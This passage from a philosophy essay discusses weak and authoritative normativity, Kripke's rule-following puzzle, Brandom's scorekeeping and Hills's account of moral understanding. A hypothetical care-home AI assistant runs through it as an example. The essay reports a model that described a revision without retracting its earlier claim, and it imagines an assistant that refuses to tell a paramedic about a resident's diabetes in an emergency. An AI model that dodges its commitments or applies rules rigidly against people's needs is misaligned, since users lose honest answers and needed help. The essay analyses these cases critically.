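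Southwood also points out that a convention in Lewis's sense need not involve any thought about what people ought to do. Suppose the men in an office wear bright ties on Fridays because each wants to wear one if the others do. Nobody thinks a man in a grey tie has done anything wrong, and thinking so might spoil the fun. The habit of keeping right could have been like this. Drivers would have regarded someone on the left as reckless, but not as breaking a rule. Most real road conventions are both a habit that makes one side safer and a standard by which people criticise drivers who use the other.

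### Reducible reasons need not be weak

A driver who wants to get home has a reducible reason to keep right, since the reason consists in his wanting to get home and in facts about where other people drive. But it seems that he really ought to keep right. It would be odd to tell him that keeping right is merely correct by some standard and that he may ignore it, as he might ignore the treehouse rule. So whether a reason is reducible and whether it is weak are separate matters, and the two distinctions together give four possibilities.

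| | Weak | Authoritative |
|---|---|---|
| **Reducible** | The scornful guest's reason to reply in the third person | On a Humean view, the driver's reason to keep right, given that he wants to get home |
| **Irreducible** | Probably none | On a realist view, the driver's reason to stop for an injured stranger, whatever he wants |

The bottom left cell is probably empty because a merely weak reason counts in favour of an act only according to some standard. A fact that counts in favour of an act independently of any standard bears on what one really ought to do.

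Philosophers disagree about whether anything belongs in the top right cell. Olson would leave it empty, since he thinks a reason that comes down to a desire isn't normative. But McPherson and Plunkett think one can plausibly read Mark Schroeder's and Sharon Street's Humean theories as filling it. Someone who traces a reason back to a desire therefore needs a further argument to show that the reason is weak. Gerritsen thinks philosophers often miss this because the best-known theories of authority treat authority as irreducible, and philosophers mistake this feature of the theories for part of the concept.

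If the Humeans are right, conventions can have authority too. Gerritsen's example is Chelsea, who doesn't value fashion for its own sake but wants people to notice her at parties and admire her on Instagram. On a Humean view, the norms of fashion are authoritative for her, though they may be merely formal for her neighbour. Gerritsen counts this in the view's favour because people do take conventions seriously. She describes a person who can't stand the Dutch custom of greeting acquaintances with three kisses on the cheek. His visitors know this and take no offence when he refuses, so nothing moral seems to be at stake, yet it is reasonable to imagine he still feels he is doing something wrong. This is rather thin evidence, because people often still feel guilty about breaking rules they no longer think they have reason to follow.

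The Humean view also implies that if a mafioso values the mafia's rules as sincerely as anyone values honesty, they are authoritative for him, including the ones that demand violence. Most people would still tell him that he ought not to follow them. Adapting an idea of Finlay's, Gerritsen suggests that this can express the thought that most of us have no commitments supporting those rules and that he should share ours. But if the mafioso asks why he should, the Humean can appeal only to commitments the mafioso lacks. Many people will find this hard to accept, but it doesn't make the view incoherent, so the word "reducible" isn't enough to rule out the top right cell.

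### Winking every thirty seconds

McPherson and Plunkett list "wink every thirty seconds for the next week" as one norm. By the formula for standards, the fact that you last winked thirty seconds ago is a reason for you to wink now. There is also a norm against winking, so the same fact is a reason for you to keep your eyes open. For any fact and any act, there is some standard by which the fact favours the act.

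If conventions give normative reasons in this weak sense, then understanding normative reasons also takes very little. Under a rule to wink every thirty seconds, an assistant programmed to work out when the next wink is due would understand a normative reason each time. A critic will say that a notion this broad has nothing to do with normativity, and that the wink rule gives no reason of any kind.

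Some philosophers accept this and say there is only one kind of normativity, which many norms lack. Daniel Wodak adds that we can still talk about what fashion gives us reason to do without believing it, as we do when we talk about what is true in a novel. Gerritsen thinks this hides what norms have in common. Even a pointless rule sorts acts into correct and incorrect, and someone who breaks it has failed at something. She quotes Southwood's remark that nothing like this is true of the history of the printing press or the contents of a Woolworths supermarket.

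McPherson and Plunkett can accept that even arbitrary standards have generic normativity, because they introduced the term to mark what all standards share. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people follow a standard of shaking hands with strangers and not one of winking at them every thirty seconds.

A more selective view counts only norms that are in force. In *The Authority of Formality*, Woods (2018) argues that people take etiquette, law, honour and the rules of games less seriously than they should. Woods grants that these standards don't provide reasons intrinsically, the way many think morality does. But a community treats them as important for judging behaviour and as licensing sanctions against violators, and Woods thinks this role gives them a distinctive kind of normativity. The wink rule has no such role, and neither does Gerritsen's made-up rule that everyone must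 touch their nose three times before speaking. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) also acknowledge that a social norm's being in force seems to matter, and that this complicates the contrast between treehouse rules and what one really ought to do.

One could build this into the formula by replacing "some standard" with "some standard in force in A's community". The wink rule then gives nobody a reason, and the rule about third-person replies gives one only where people still observe it. The treehouse case is less clear, because the hat rule is in force among the seven-year-olds, who will complain about a bare head, but it is not obvious that the father who has come to announce dinner belongs to their community.

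Being in force doesn't make a norm authoritative. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, notes that norms that exist as a matter of social fact can result from injustice and help to perpetuate it. If everyone punishes women who don't bow to men, a woman may have an excellent reason to bow, but that reason comes from her wish to avoid punishment. Restricting the view to norms in force excludes the winking case and leaves a weak sense of "reason" that is at least connected with how people live.

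Southwood goes further and argues that social norms have an authority of their own. On this account, a social norm consists of shared judgements about what one must do, which people justify partly by the thought "this is how we do things". Oxford dons think that they must pass the port to the left partly because that is what dons do. Moral judgements are different. If Kofi says that one mustn't commit genocide, and his reason is that it isn't done around here, we will doubt that he is making a moral judgement.

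A social norm can exist even without the corresponding practice. Southwood imagines a Moldova where everyone condemns urinating in public swimming pools but nearly everyone secretly does it. The norm survives because each person thinks the others abstain and would be appalled to learn the truth. A theory that identified social norms with what people regularly do would imply that this norm had disappeared.

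According to Southwood, social norms give the members of a group a recognised right to demand things of one another. A don who passes the port to the right must answer to the other dons, but not to a tourist. Moral demands have no such limit, since anyone can object to cruelty. This helps explain why a breach of etiquette can seem worse than an illegal move in chess. But it doesn't show that the dons really ought to pass the port to the left. Southwood says that the members see the practice as having this importance, and that they may be mistaken. A sexist society's rule that women must bow to men fits the account as well as the port rule does, because its members recognise a right to demand obedience, whether or not anyone actually has that right.

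### Doing without authority

All of this assumes that there is a further status, authority, that the rule about port may lack. Foot doubted this long ago, and McPherson and Plunkett quote her remark that the "ought" in question "makes no sense at all". Howard and Laskowski think that it makes sense but that we don't need it.

Howard and Laskowski start from a person who must choose between staying to help, which morality requires, and taking the money and running, which is prudent. On what they call the domain view, morality and prudence are separate standpoints, and each could include every consideration while giving more weight to its own concerns. Settling the conflict then seems to require a third standpoint with authority over both. On the subset view, which they prefer, moral and prudential reasons are parts of a single collection of reasons. What the person ought to do depends on the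 balance of the whole collection, so she doesn't need a third standpoint.

Etiquette seems to pose a problem for this proposal. If reasons of etiquette belong to the collection, they appear to have the same standing as moral reasons, and if they don't, the collection is incomplete. Howard and Laskowski include them but give them very little weight. To those who feel that etiquette and morality differ in kind, they reply that a large enough difference in degree can look like a difference in kind. Winning the Powerball lottery changes a person's life and winning at the local bingo night doesn't, though both prizes are money.

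People can also ignore etiquette in a way they can't ignore morality. Howard and Laskowski explain this by distinguishing reasons that everyone has from reasons that only some people have. The mafia's code of silence, the Omertà, gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it, so everyone else can ignore it. If the code requires one of these mafiosi to commit extortion, he has a reason to do it, but a feeble one that moral reasons easily defeat.

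A defender of authority may answer that there could be other ways of weighing all the reasons, including a perverse one that recommends whatever the ordinary "ought" forbids, so something would have to single out the right way. Howard and Laskowski reply that the right way is the one that gives a true answer to the question of what to do. For example, nobody whose kitchen is on fire would consider tying their family to the table just because some alternative to reasons favoured it.

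They also think that the notion of authority explains nothing. Drunk driving is a serious matter, unlike moving a pawn three squares, because it kills people. Adding that the deaths are an *authoritative* reason against it doesn't improve the explanation. Someone who sees all the reasons and then asks where their authority is resembles Gilbert Ryle's tourist, who has seen all the Oxford colleges and asks where the university is. And they find it perverse to suppose that good people care most deeply about what is authoritative, since good people care about things like pain and promises.

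Howard and Laskowski's account of deliberation bears on what an agent needs in order to understand reasons. They imagine a virtuous person whose desires are as strong as the reasons behind them. She wants to stay and help if doing so would benefit others and not her. She learns that it would, and so forms the intention to stay. She doesn't use the words "ought" or "reason" in her thinking, yet she has taken account of the conflict and hasn't chosen arbitrarily. If this is possible, an agent can respond well to reasons without having the concept of authority, or even of a reason.

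However, an agent can lack a concept that we need to describe what the agent is doing. Gerritsen, who is not writing about Howard and Laskowski, usefully distinguishes the "ought" that settles conflicts from the notion of authority. We use that "ought" to decide what to do after considering both morality and prudence, but we first need the notion of authority to determine which norms merit consideration at all. Howard and Laskowski's arguments are mostly about settling conflicts. Even if the balance of all the reasons settles every conflict, it can't determine what counts as a reason.

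If the wink rule gives reasons that belong to the collection, then so do the rule against winking and countless others, and "all the reasons" includes a reason for everything. If it doesn't, Howard and Laskowski need to distinguish standards that give reasons from standards that merely apply to people. They already rely on such a distinction when they hold that the Omertà gives no reasons to people who don't accept it. By the same principle, etiquette gives the scornful guest no reason to reply in the third person. But Foot was surely right that he still breaks the rule if he doesn't. So the rule applies to him without giving him a reason, and a defender of the weak sense can say that this is all weak normativity was ever meant to be.

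Howard and Laskowski can accept this and keep the word "reason" for what bears on what to do. In their view, all normativity is authoritative to some degree, so the adjective "authoritative" is redundant. The dispute is then largely about words, and they have a fair complaint about the grander words. McPherson and Plunkett take seriously the possibility of several equally good notions of authority, which could lead to conflicting verdicts. If so, there may be no single thing that one "really and truly" ought to do, although the wink rule could still lack authority under all of these notions.

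When the paramedic asks about the unconscious resident, Howard and Laskowski would have the assistant give great weight to the danger to her life and very little to the house rule. It could do this without any idea of authority. But if it also gave a little weight to the rule about winking, and a little more to the rule against it, it would be treating as reasons things no nurse in the building would think to weigh.

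## The view that following a norm takes membership of a practice

Some philosophers hold that following a rule requires membership of a practice in which people correct one another and hold one another to what they have said. On this view, an AI assistant outside any such practice may seem to follow a house rule when it turns away every nosy neighbour and cites the rule each time, but it merely conforms to the rule. It is also in no position to understand the reasons the rule gives.

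### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that following a norm takes other people comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and starts with arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him and didn't endorse it.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Nobody has added every number, so some number will serve for anyone.) You work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic tells you that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5. She thinks that by "plus" you have always meant quaddition, or "quus", which works like this:

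- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, then *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

| Numbers | By addition | By quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All the sums you have ever done are like those in the first two rows, so they fit both rules. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but to refute it, you would have to point to some fact about you that made addition the rule you were following. The sceptic lets you remember everything you have ever done or thought. If you still can't find such a fact, she concludes that there wasn't one, and that there isn't one now either.

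According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the problem extends to the contents of beliefs and intentions. So it doesn't help to say that you intended to add, because the sceptic will ask what made it an intention to add and not to quadd. She can ask the same question about the house rule. A year of refusals fits both "never disclose without consent" and "never disclose without consent until 2030, and after that tell anyone who asks". A longer record would rule out some of these odd rules but leave infinitely many others, as would any test of a machine's moral reasoning.

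You might protest that you learned addition as a general method, not from a list of answers. For example, you learned to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all. But the sceptic can ask what you meant by "counting". Perhaps you meant something that agrees with counting for small heaps but gives 5 for a heap made from larger ones. If you explain "counting" by another rule, she will reinterpret the words of that rule too.

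### What a person would have said

A more promising answer, given by dispositionalists, is that you meant addition because you would have said 125 if asked. Your dispositions cover sums you never did, but not all sums. Some numbers are so long that you would die before taking them in, so you have no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for such numbers.

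People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", then 28 is the right answer to the question as she understands it, and she can never get a sum wrong. Kripke also objected that a disposition concerns what you *will* say, whereas meaning addition bears on what you *should* say.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions cover more cases than Kripke allowed. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before anyone got it there. Perhaps you are similarly disposed to give the sum of numbers you will never live to consider. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine you adding those numbers we have to give you something like a brain the size of the universe.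 With such a brain you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this shows that you have the potential to be world champion.

Boghossian's answer seems right, but the problem of mistakes remains whether or not it is. A dispositionalist could say that only answers given in good conditions count, but she then needs a principle for deriving a meaning from those answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) points out that the sceptic can ask why that principle is the right one, rather than another that derives quaddition from the same answers.

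Looking inside a machine doesn't help either. A calculator is finite and sometimes breaks. To call its odd answer a malfunction rather than the right answer to a quus-like problem, we have to know what its designer meant it to compute, which raises the question about meaning again.

### Agreement with other people

Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up looking for a fact about the individual and asks instead when people are willing to say that Jones means addition. They say it when his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and when his mistakes look like slips in a procedure they share. An answer of 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't look like such a slip. Talking this way is useful because it helps people decide, for example, which grocers to trust when they want five apples.

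This communal reply faces three problems. It offers a rule for when to say that someone means addition, but if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is no fact about whether anyone follows that one. The community has also done only finitely many sums, so its past answers fit quus-like rules just as one person's do. And if the correct answer is whatever the community says, the whole community can never be wrong, which is hard to accept about arithmetic and even harder to accept about cruelty.

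Some philosophers take these difficulties to show that the fact that a person means addition is basic and can't be explained in other terms. If they are right, the puzzle gives no reason to bring in other people. Those who do bring in other people usually think that agreement isn't enough, and that people must also treat one another's answers as right or wrong. They have tried to say what that involves.

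### Fitting a pattern and obeying a rule

Wilfrid Sellars thought that the contrast between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it leaves out an important case. A toddler who shoves a knight two squares forward and one across makes a legal chess move by luck, so she merely conforms to the rule. A beginner who reads the rules of chess, keeps them in mind and moves the knight accordingly obeys a rule that she represents to herself. Most speech is like neither case. A fluent speaker who says "she goes" rather than "she go" doesn't get it right by luck, but she needn't have any rule of grammar in mind.

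Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour. It occurs *because* of the pattern, although nobody need intend to produce the pattern. His example was the dance of a honeybee that has returned from a clover field. The bee makes each turn because the turn belongs to a dance that helped earlier colonies survive. In a 1974 passage quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars explained the human case by training, in which teachers reinforce tendencies to fit the pattern and extinguish tendencies to depart from it.

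Without pattern-governed behaviour, nobody could learn a first language. If speaking meant obeying rules one represents, a child would need a language in which to represent the rules of her first language, and another before that. On Sellars's account, the parents obey the rules by acting on their knowledge of how a child ought to speak, while the child only acquires the habits.

The locked filing cabinet in the care home merely fits the confidentiality rule. Software that its developers rewarded for refusing to share confidential information shows pattern-governed behaviour. An assistant obeys the rule if it represents the rule and refuses in order to comply with it.

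But a pigeon's learned habit of pecking at a red button is also pattern-governed, and it isn't speech. Sellars thought a habit is linguistic because of its place among the moves of a language, such as passing from "it's red" to "it's coloured". Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are.

### Keeping score

Robert Brandom, who builds on Sellars, does try to say what the moves are. He starts by rejecting two accounts of rule-following, which Sambrotta (2026) describes in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. "Regularism" identifies following a rule with behaving regularly, so it can't distinguish someone bound by the rule from someone whose behavior happens to match it. "Regulism" identifies following a rule with consulting an explicit rule at every step, which leads to the regress of interpretations. Brandom thinks that people can treat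 a performance as correct or incorrect before they can state any rule, and that rules only make explicit what they were already doing.

In Brandom's account, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and other people may ask what entitles her to it. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, explains that listeners keep a kind of score, tracking what each speaker has committed herself to and which of those commitments she can defend. Giving a reason changes the score. It can entitle a speaker to a claim or restore an entitlement that someone has challenged.

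Suppose the assistant tells a resident's neighbour, "She hasn't consented, so I can't discuss her illness with you." This also commits the assistant to not discussing the illness with the neighbour's wife, even if it has never thought about the wife. Lo Presti (2020) says in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI* that speakers are responsible for what follows from their claims, whether or not they know it or like it. The neighbour then produces a consent form signed by the resident. The form is incompatible with the assistant's claim, so the assistant loses its entitlement to that claim. It must withdraw the claim or give some reason to distrust the form.

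On this view, to grasp a claim is to know what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out. All three depend on what else one accepts. Red is a sign of ripeness in a raspberry but of unripeness in a blackberry, so what one can infer from "it's red" depends on which berry one takes it to be. Nobody can trace every consequence of what they say, but they have to be able to trace some. Lo Presti gives the example of someone who announces that it's raining in Rio but accepts no commitment about what reason there is to think so. We wouldn't credit him with believing it.

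On this view, the assistant understands the resident's missing consent as a reason if it can use that reason to defend a refusal, see what else the reason commits it to, and recognise what would defeat the reason. When the colleague shouts that the resident could die, an assistant competent in the practice would see that the danger might remove its entitlement to go on refusing.

Parfit would object that the danger favours speaking up even if nobody in the building would count it against a refusal. Brandom's partial answer is that each scorekeeper distinguishes between what a speaker takes her commitments to be and what they really are, so even universal agreement doesn't settle what she is committed to. But this shows only that people *treat* reasons as independent of opinion. An error theorist could accept that and still deny that any reasons are independent of it.

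### Does correctness imply an "ought"?

When Kripke complains that dispositions leave out what you *should* say, he assumes that meaning something by a word creates obligations. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian defended this assumption by inferring obligation from correctness. If a speaker means green by "green", then it is correct for her to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green. So she *ought* to apply it if and only if the thing is green.

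Hardly anyone disputes the premise. The conclusion needs some revision, because nobody could apply "green" to every green thing. One suggestion is that a speaker ought to apply it to a thing *only if* the thing is green. But if the thing is red, this implies only that she has no duty to call it green, so she is still free to do so. Daniel Whiting suggests replacing "ought" with "may", so that she may call a thing green if and only if it is green.

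Anandi Hattiangadi denies that any such conclusion follows, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. They say that "correct" here only sorts uses of the word into two groups, such as true and false. A machine can sort eggs by whether they fit a box, but the eggs that don't fit have not violated any obligation. What a speaker ought to do with true and false sentences depends on what she wants, just as the weather bears on how she ought to dress only if she wants to stay dry. Hattiangadi adds that if neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether she tells the truth, she has no obligation to use "green" correctly.

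Whiting answers that she would still be violating a semantic obligation, though not a serious one. He also thinks it is a conceptual truth that "correct" is a normative word. Glüer and Wikforss point out that dictionaries also list non-normative uses. The encyclopedia's entry on the subject, which they co-wrote, concludes that the argument needs a further premise. That conclusion is not neutral, but it looks right. By 2005, Boghossian himself was criticising the idea that meaning is normative. In a later discussion, he notes that the critics tend to call a notion normative only if claims that use it entail an "ought", and he asks how much the label matters.

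Sorting is already enough for weak normativity by McPherson and Plunkett's definition, since a use of "green" can meet the standard or fail to. But Hattiangadi denies that anyone ought to meet the standard. Whiting's trivial obligation isn't authoritative either, or at least he would need to say more to show that it was.

Alan Millar's position is perhaps the most useful here. He thinks that a speaker who uses a word with its ordinary meaning joins a practice and takes on a commitment. If she finds that she has been saying "arcane" when she meant "ancient", she has to change her usage. It doesn't follow that she ought to be in the practice, and she may have good reason to leave it. If so, commitments resemble obligations under the Omertà. A mafioso who has accepted the code is committed to silence, and the others can hold him to it, yet he may have good reason to talk. A sociologist could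 work out his commitments without sharing any of them. Membership of a practice could therefore explain how people follow norms, but it wouldn't give any norm authority.

### Whether language models hold commitments

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually tune them with human ratings so that the kinds of reply people prefer become more likely. This tuning is close to what Sellars meant by selective reinforcement. A tuned model that apologises for an error does so because apologies fitted a pattern that people rewarded. It doesn't follow that the model has taken on a commitment.

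Sambrotta, commenting on *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, agrees with the paper that models take on no commitments. They respond to statistical norms about which words occur together, and no amount of statistics gives them a grasp of what follows from what. Their outputs are at best simulated assertions, which Sambrotta suggests calling "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of an assertion but nobody takes responsibility for them. He also rejects the view that models are "proto-asserters", a little like small children, because children learn from people who treat them as answerable for what they say, whereas developers only calibrate a model.

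The contrast with children is not obviously so sharp. Parents correct toddlers long before the toddlers can answer for anything, and on Sellars's account toddlers begin with only reinforced habits. If children can start there and become speakers, the use of reinforcement can't be what excludes models from the practice. Sambrotta needs the other half of his contrast, that people treat the child as someone who will answer for what she says. That concerns how others treat the learner more than what happens inside the learner.

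Some philosophers argue that models lack the ability to tell correct thoughts and behaviour from incorrect ones and to regulate themselves and others accordingly. They think this explains many of the models' failures to understand other people and monitor their own thinking. They see no technical obstacle to building this ability. They think developers haven't built it because a machine that had it might deserve something like the status of a person, which would make it awkward to use as a tool.

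Muhammad looked for a case of a model failing to take responsibility for a commitment. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to reconsider, using harsher terms such as "commodification of intimacy". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, arguing that governments regulate social media without banning it. It didn't explain why that comparison should still hold if companies are exploiting people.

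Finally, Muhammad told the model to suppose that long-term studies had found AI companions worsen mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict with its earlier claim and said a ban would become more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described what a revision would involve but did not make one.

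This is thin evidence, as Muhammad partly concedes. It comes from one short conversation with one model, and he grants that people often blur their own changes of mind. The studies were also imaginary. A careful person asked to suppose that such studies exist will say what she would conclude *if* they did, and she has no reason to withdraw anything. Showing a model real evidence against something it had claimed would be a better test.

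Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no such experiment could settle the matter. On this account, to hold a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". In Fenoglio's view, a model produces candidate moves and people decide what they count as. Only people enforce the standards of correctness and bear the consequences when something goes wrong, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. Groups of models have developed conventions among themselves, but Fenoglio says these count as norms only if people eventually treat them as norms. Fenoglio thinks better models will make all this more tempting to forget but won't change it.

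Fenoglio supports this with Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct for it. But the same is true of an isolated person, and models aren't isolated, since people constantly question and correct them. Kripke's argument may show that a rule-follower needs to interact with others, but it doesn't show that a model in constant conversation fails to do so. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the required position. The account rules out inferring a model's standing from its abilities, which is a weaker claim than that machines can never hold commitments.

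### What would decide the matter

On the opposing view, a speaker joins a linguistic practice by taking up what others say, repairing misunderstandings and accepting correction. Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that models already do this. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Louvre. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, and the model apologises and tells him about a replica of the Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. The conversation breaks down and recovers, as conversations between people do, and Leighton sees no need to look for hidden intentions before calling this participation.

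Leighton nevertheless doesn't claim that models hold commitments. He argues that they are sensitive to norms but not responsible to them, because responsibility requires a speaker who recognises her claims as her own. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, then accepts that it is Canberra, may say Sydney again in the next conversation. Leighton takes this to show that it never really revised anything. But a person with severe amnesia might also repeat the mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that she hadn't meant her correction when she made it.

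Leighton later says more precisely what is missing. A system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain what it does later, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict by defending, revising or retracting what it had said. Storing old conversations isn't enough, because a model can retrieve a claim without treating it as binding. One could look for these things in a system, which fits badly with Leighton's other remark that the gap is conceptual and that better training won't close it.

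Someone who thinks that tracking and repair are enough could accept Leighton's list and say that owning a commitment is just doing these things reliably for long enough. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, offers a similar but more exact test. Under this test, an agent has a commitment to a norm if and only if it can keep doing as well as its resources allow by switching to a suitable strategy when those resources change. For example, if the care-home assistant loses most of its memory, it might stop reading whole files and check only the consent register. The more limitations it can cope with in this way, the stronger its commitment.

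The test has the advantage of not requiring us to find beliefs or intentions inside the machine, but it may be too easy to pass. A chess program that searches more cleverly when it has less memory could come close to passing, yet few people would say it holds itself to winning. Fleig-Goldstein quotes Akeel Bilgrami's view that a committed agent must be ready to criticise itself, or accept criticism, when it falls short. It isn't clear why adapting well to a smaller memory would guarantee that readiness.

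Suppose the assistant tells a night nurse on Monday that the confidentiality rule has no exceptions, then tells the paramedic about the diabetes on Tuesday. If it goes back to the nurse unprompted, withdraws what it said, explains why the emergency was different and handles later emergencies in the same way, it has done what Leighton asks. Sambrotta could still call this a simulation, but he would have to explain what a sincere withdrawal has that this one lacks. Fenoglio would also want to know whether the home's staff address their complaints to the assistant or to the company that sells it, and whether the assistant has anything to lose if they stop trusting it. An observer could find out about these arrangements, but observing the home will not answer the philosophical question of whether commitment consists in them.

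Even a full member of the practice might not understand much about the reasons behind the rule. A clerk could answer for everything he says about confidentiality, promptly withdraw any mistaken claim and accept the blame for it, yet have no idea why anyone would want to keep an illness private.

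## Moral understanding as the ability to explain and extend judgements

People can know that an act is wrong without knowing why, because someone they trust has told them so. Alison Hills imagined Eleanor, who likes meat but has begun to wonder whether she should eat it. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is usually right about such things, so Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, but if someone asked her why, she could only say that her friend had told her so.

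Many philosophers find this troubling, although they would take an accountant's word about tax. Hills (2013) considers several explanations in *Moral Testimony*. There may be no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on, or it may be impossible to pass on just by telling. Relying on the friend might also be bad for Eleanor's character. The explanation that matters most here is that Eleanor should seek moral understanding and use it to make up her own mind.

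Kenneth Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this explanation with Kant's demand that people act because of duty and not merely in accordance with it. Eleanor can turn down a steak, but she does so because of her friend's opinion, which isn't what makes eating the steak wrong. Hills compares a virtuous person to a moral compass and, as *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* points out, contrasts being one's own compass with merely having access to one. Eleanor has access to one only while she can consult her friend.

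It doesn't follow that Eleanor should have ignored her friend. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives her at most knowledge, but finds no reason yet to think she would understand more by disregarding it. Boyd argues that testimony can also give understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. If the friend had explained her view, and Eleanor had raised objections until she saw the point, it would be odd to count the help against her understanding. Hills can agree, because on her account understanding depends on what Eleanor can do afterwards.

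### Six abilities

Let *p* be a moral judgement, such as that eating meat is wrong, and let *q* be the reason why it is so. In the list that Semler takes from Hills, someone who understands why *p* can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probably so;
4. draw a similar conclusion, *p′*, from a similar reason, *q′*;
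5. give the right explanation, *q*, on learning that *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q′*, on learning that *p′*.

Eleanor may have the first ability, since she could perhaps follow an explanation if her friend offered one, but she lacks most of the others. Suppose eating meat is wrong because of the animals' suffering. Someone who understood this could reason about whether it is also wrong to eat eggs from caged hens, or mussels, which probably feel nothing, whereas Eleanor would have to ask her friend again.

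Suppose there are two assistants at the care home. The first can only quote the house rule to the neighbour, and will quote it to his wife if she asks tomorrow. This assistant has all six abilities, and understands perfectly well why *p*, if *p* is the judgement that telling him would break the house rule. But it has at best part of the explanation for why telling him would be *wrong*. So we have to specify which judgement an assistant must explain before we ask whether it has the six abilities.

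The second assistant sees that confidentiality protects the residents' say over who knows about their illnesses, and lets them speak frankly to the nurses. When the paramedic asks, it works out that the resident would almost certainly want him to know, so it tells him about her diabetes and insulin but not about her quarrel with her son, which is in the same file. The next morning the neighbour argues that he may as well know too, since the paramedic does, and the assistant still refuses to tell him. It also has the sixth ability, because if the manager says that a cleaner did wrong by leaving a file open in the lounge, although nobody read it, the assistant can work out that for an hour the resident had no say over who might read it.

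The first assistant goes wrong with the paramedic because it applies the rule where the reason for the rule no longer applies. A person who grasps why an act is wrong should also be able to notice when it would no longer be wrong. This is a reply to the possible objection that Hills asks only for similar conclusions in similar cases, and that "tell him" is the opposite of "don't tell him".

### The same abilities at the chessboard

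Suppose a beginner wants to move her bishop, and her opponent says the move is illegal. The bishop stands between her king and an enemy rook, so moving it would expose the king to capture, which the rules forbid. A good player can follow this explanation and give it herself. If she sees a bishop shielding its king from a rook, she concludes that it can't move, and she concludes the same about a knight in that position. If someone tells her that a bishop can't legally move, she looks for the piece pinning it. If someone tells her that a king can't castle although nothing stands in its way, she checks whether it would have to cross a square under attack.

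Chess also has an equivalent of the paramedic case. A bishop that shields its king from an enemy bishop may move along the diagonal between them, because it still shields the king as it moves. A player who knows what the rule about pins is for will get this right, unlike one who has only memorised "pinned pieces can't move".

None of the six abilities concerns authority. Dishaw (2024) notes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that Hills counts understanding as moral when the judgement in question is explicitly moral. The chess player and the second assistant therefore have the same abilities but differ in subject matter. An Oxford don can understand in this way why one passes the port to the left. So an agent with the six abilities can understand whatever weak reasons such norms give.

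### Understanding and truth

Dishaw uses the 1986 World Cup to show that people can understand why something is so only if it is so. Nobody understands why Brazil won that tournament, because Argentina won it. The requirement also holds for partial understanding, so a fan with a detailed theory about Brazil's midfield doesn't understand even a little of why Brazil won.

If Olson is right that no act is really wrong, then nobody understands why any act is wrong. But the second assistant and the nurse can still follow explanations, give them and extend them to new cases, and an error theorist would observe the same behaviour in them as a realist would. An error theorist therefore can't accept any test as showing that an agent understands why an act is wrong, however well the agent does on it.

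The chess player has no such problem, because it is true that her bishop can't move. An error theorist will want to say what the nurse does understand, because it would be strange if beginners understood chess but nobody understood morality. The nurse understands why telling the neighbour would break the house rule, why it would upset the resident and why the other residents would stop confiding in the staff. But according to error theory, these facts don't make telling him wrong, so she can't understand why they do.

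Without the requirement of truth, the abilities to explain and extend judgements do not seem to be enough for understanding. An astrologer may be able to explain why Tuesday is unlucky for Scorpios and extend the explanation to Leos. It seems better to say that he understands what counts as unlucky in astrology, which is a truth about astrology, than that he understands why Tuesday is unlucky.

### How a consideration bears on what to do

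The truth requirement is also a problem for people who believe in moral facts, because it implies that anyone who reaches the wrong verdict lacks explanatory understanding. Dishaw imagines Anna, a journalist about to leave for a war zone. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, but she can't keep it from them without lying. She thinks hard and decides to lie. Suppose she ought in fact to tell them the truth. Then she can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, or why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is.

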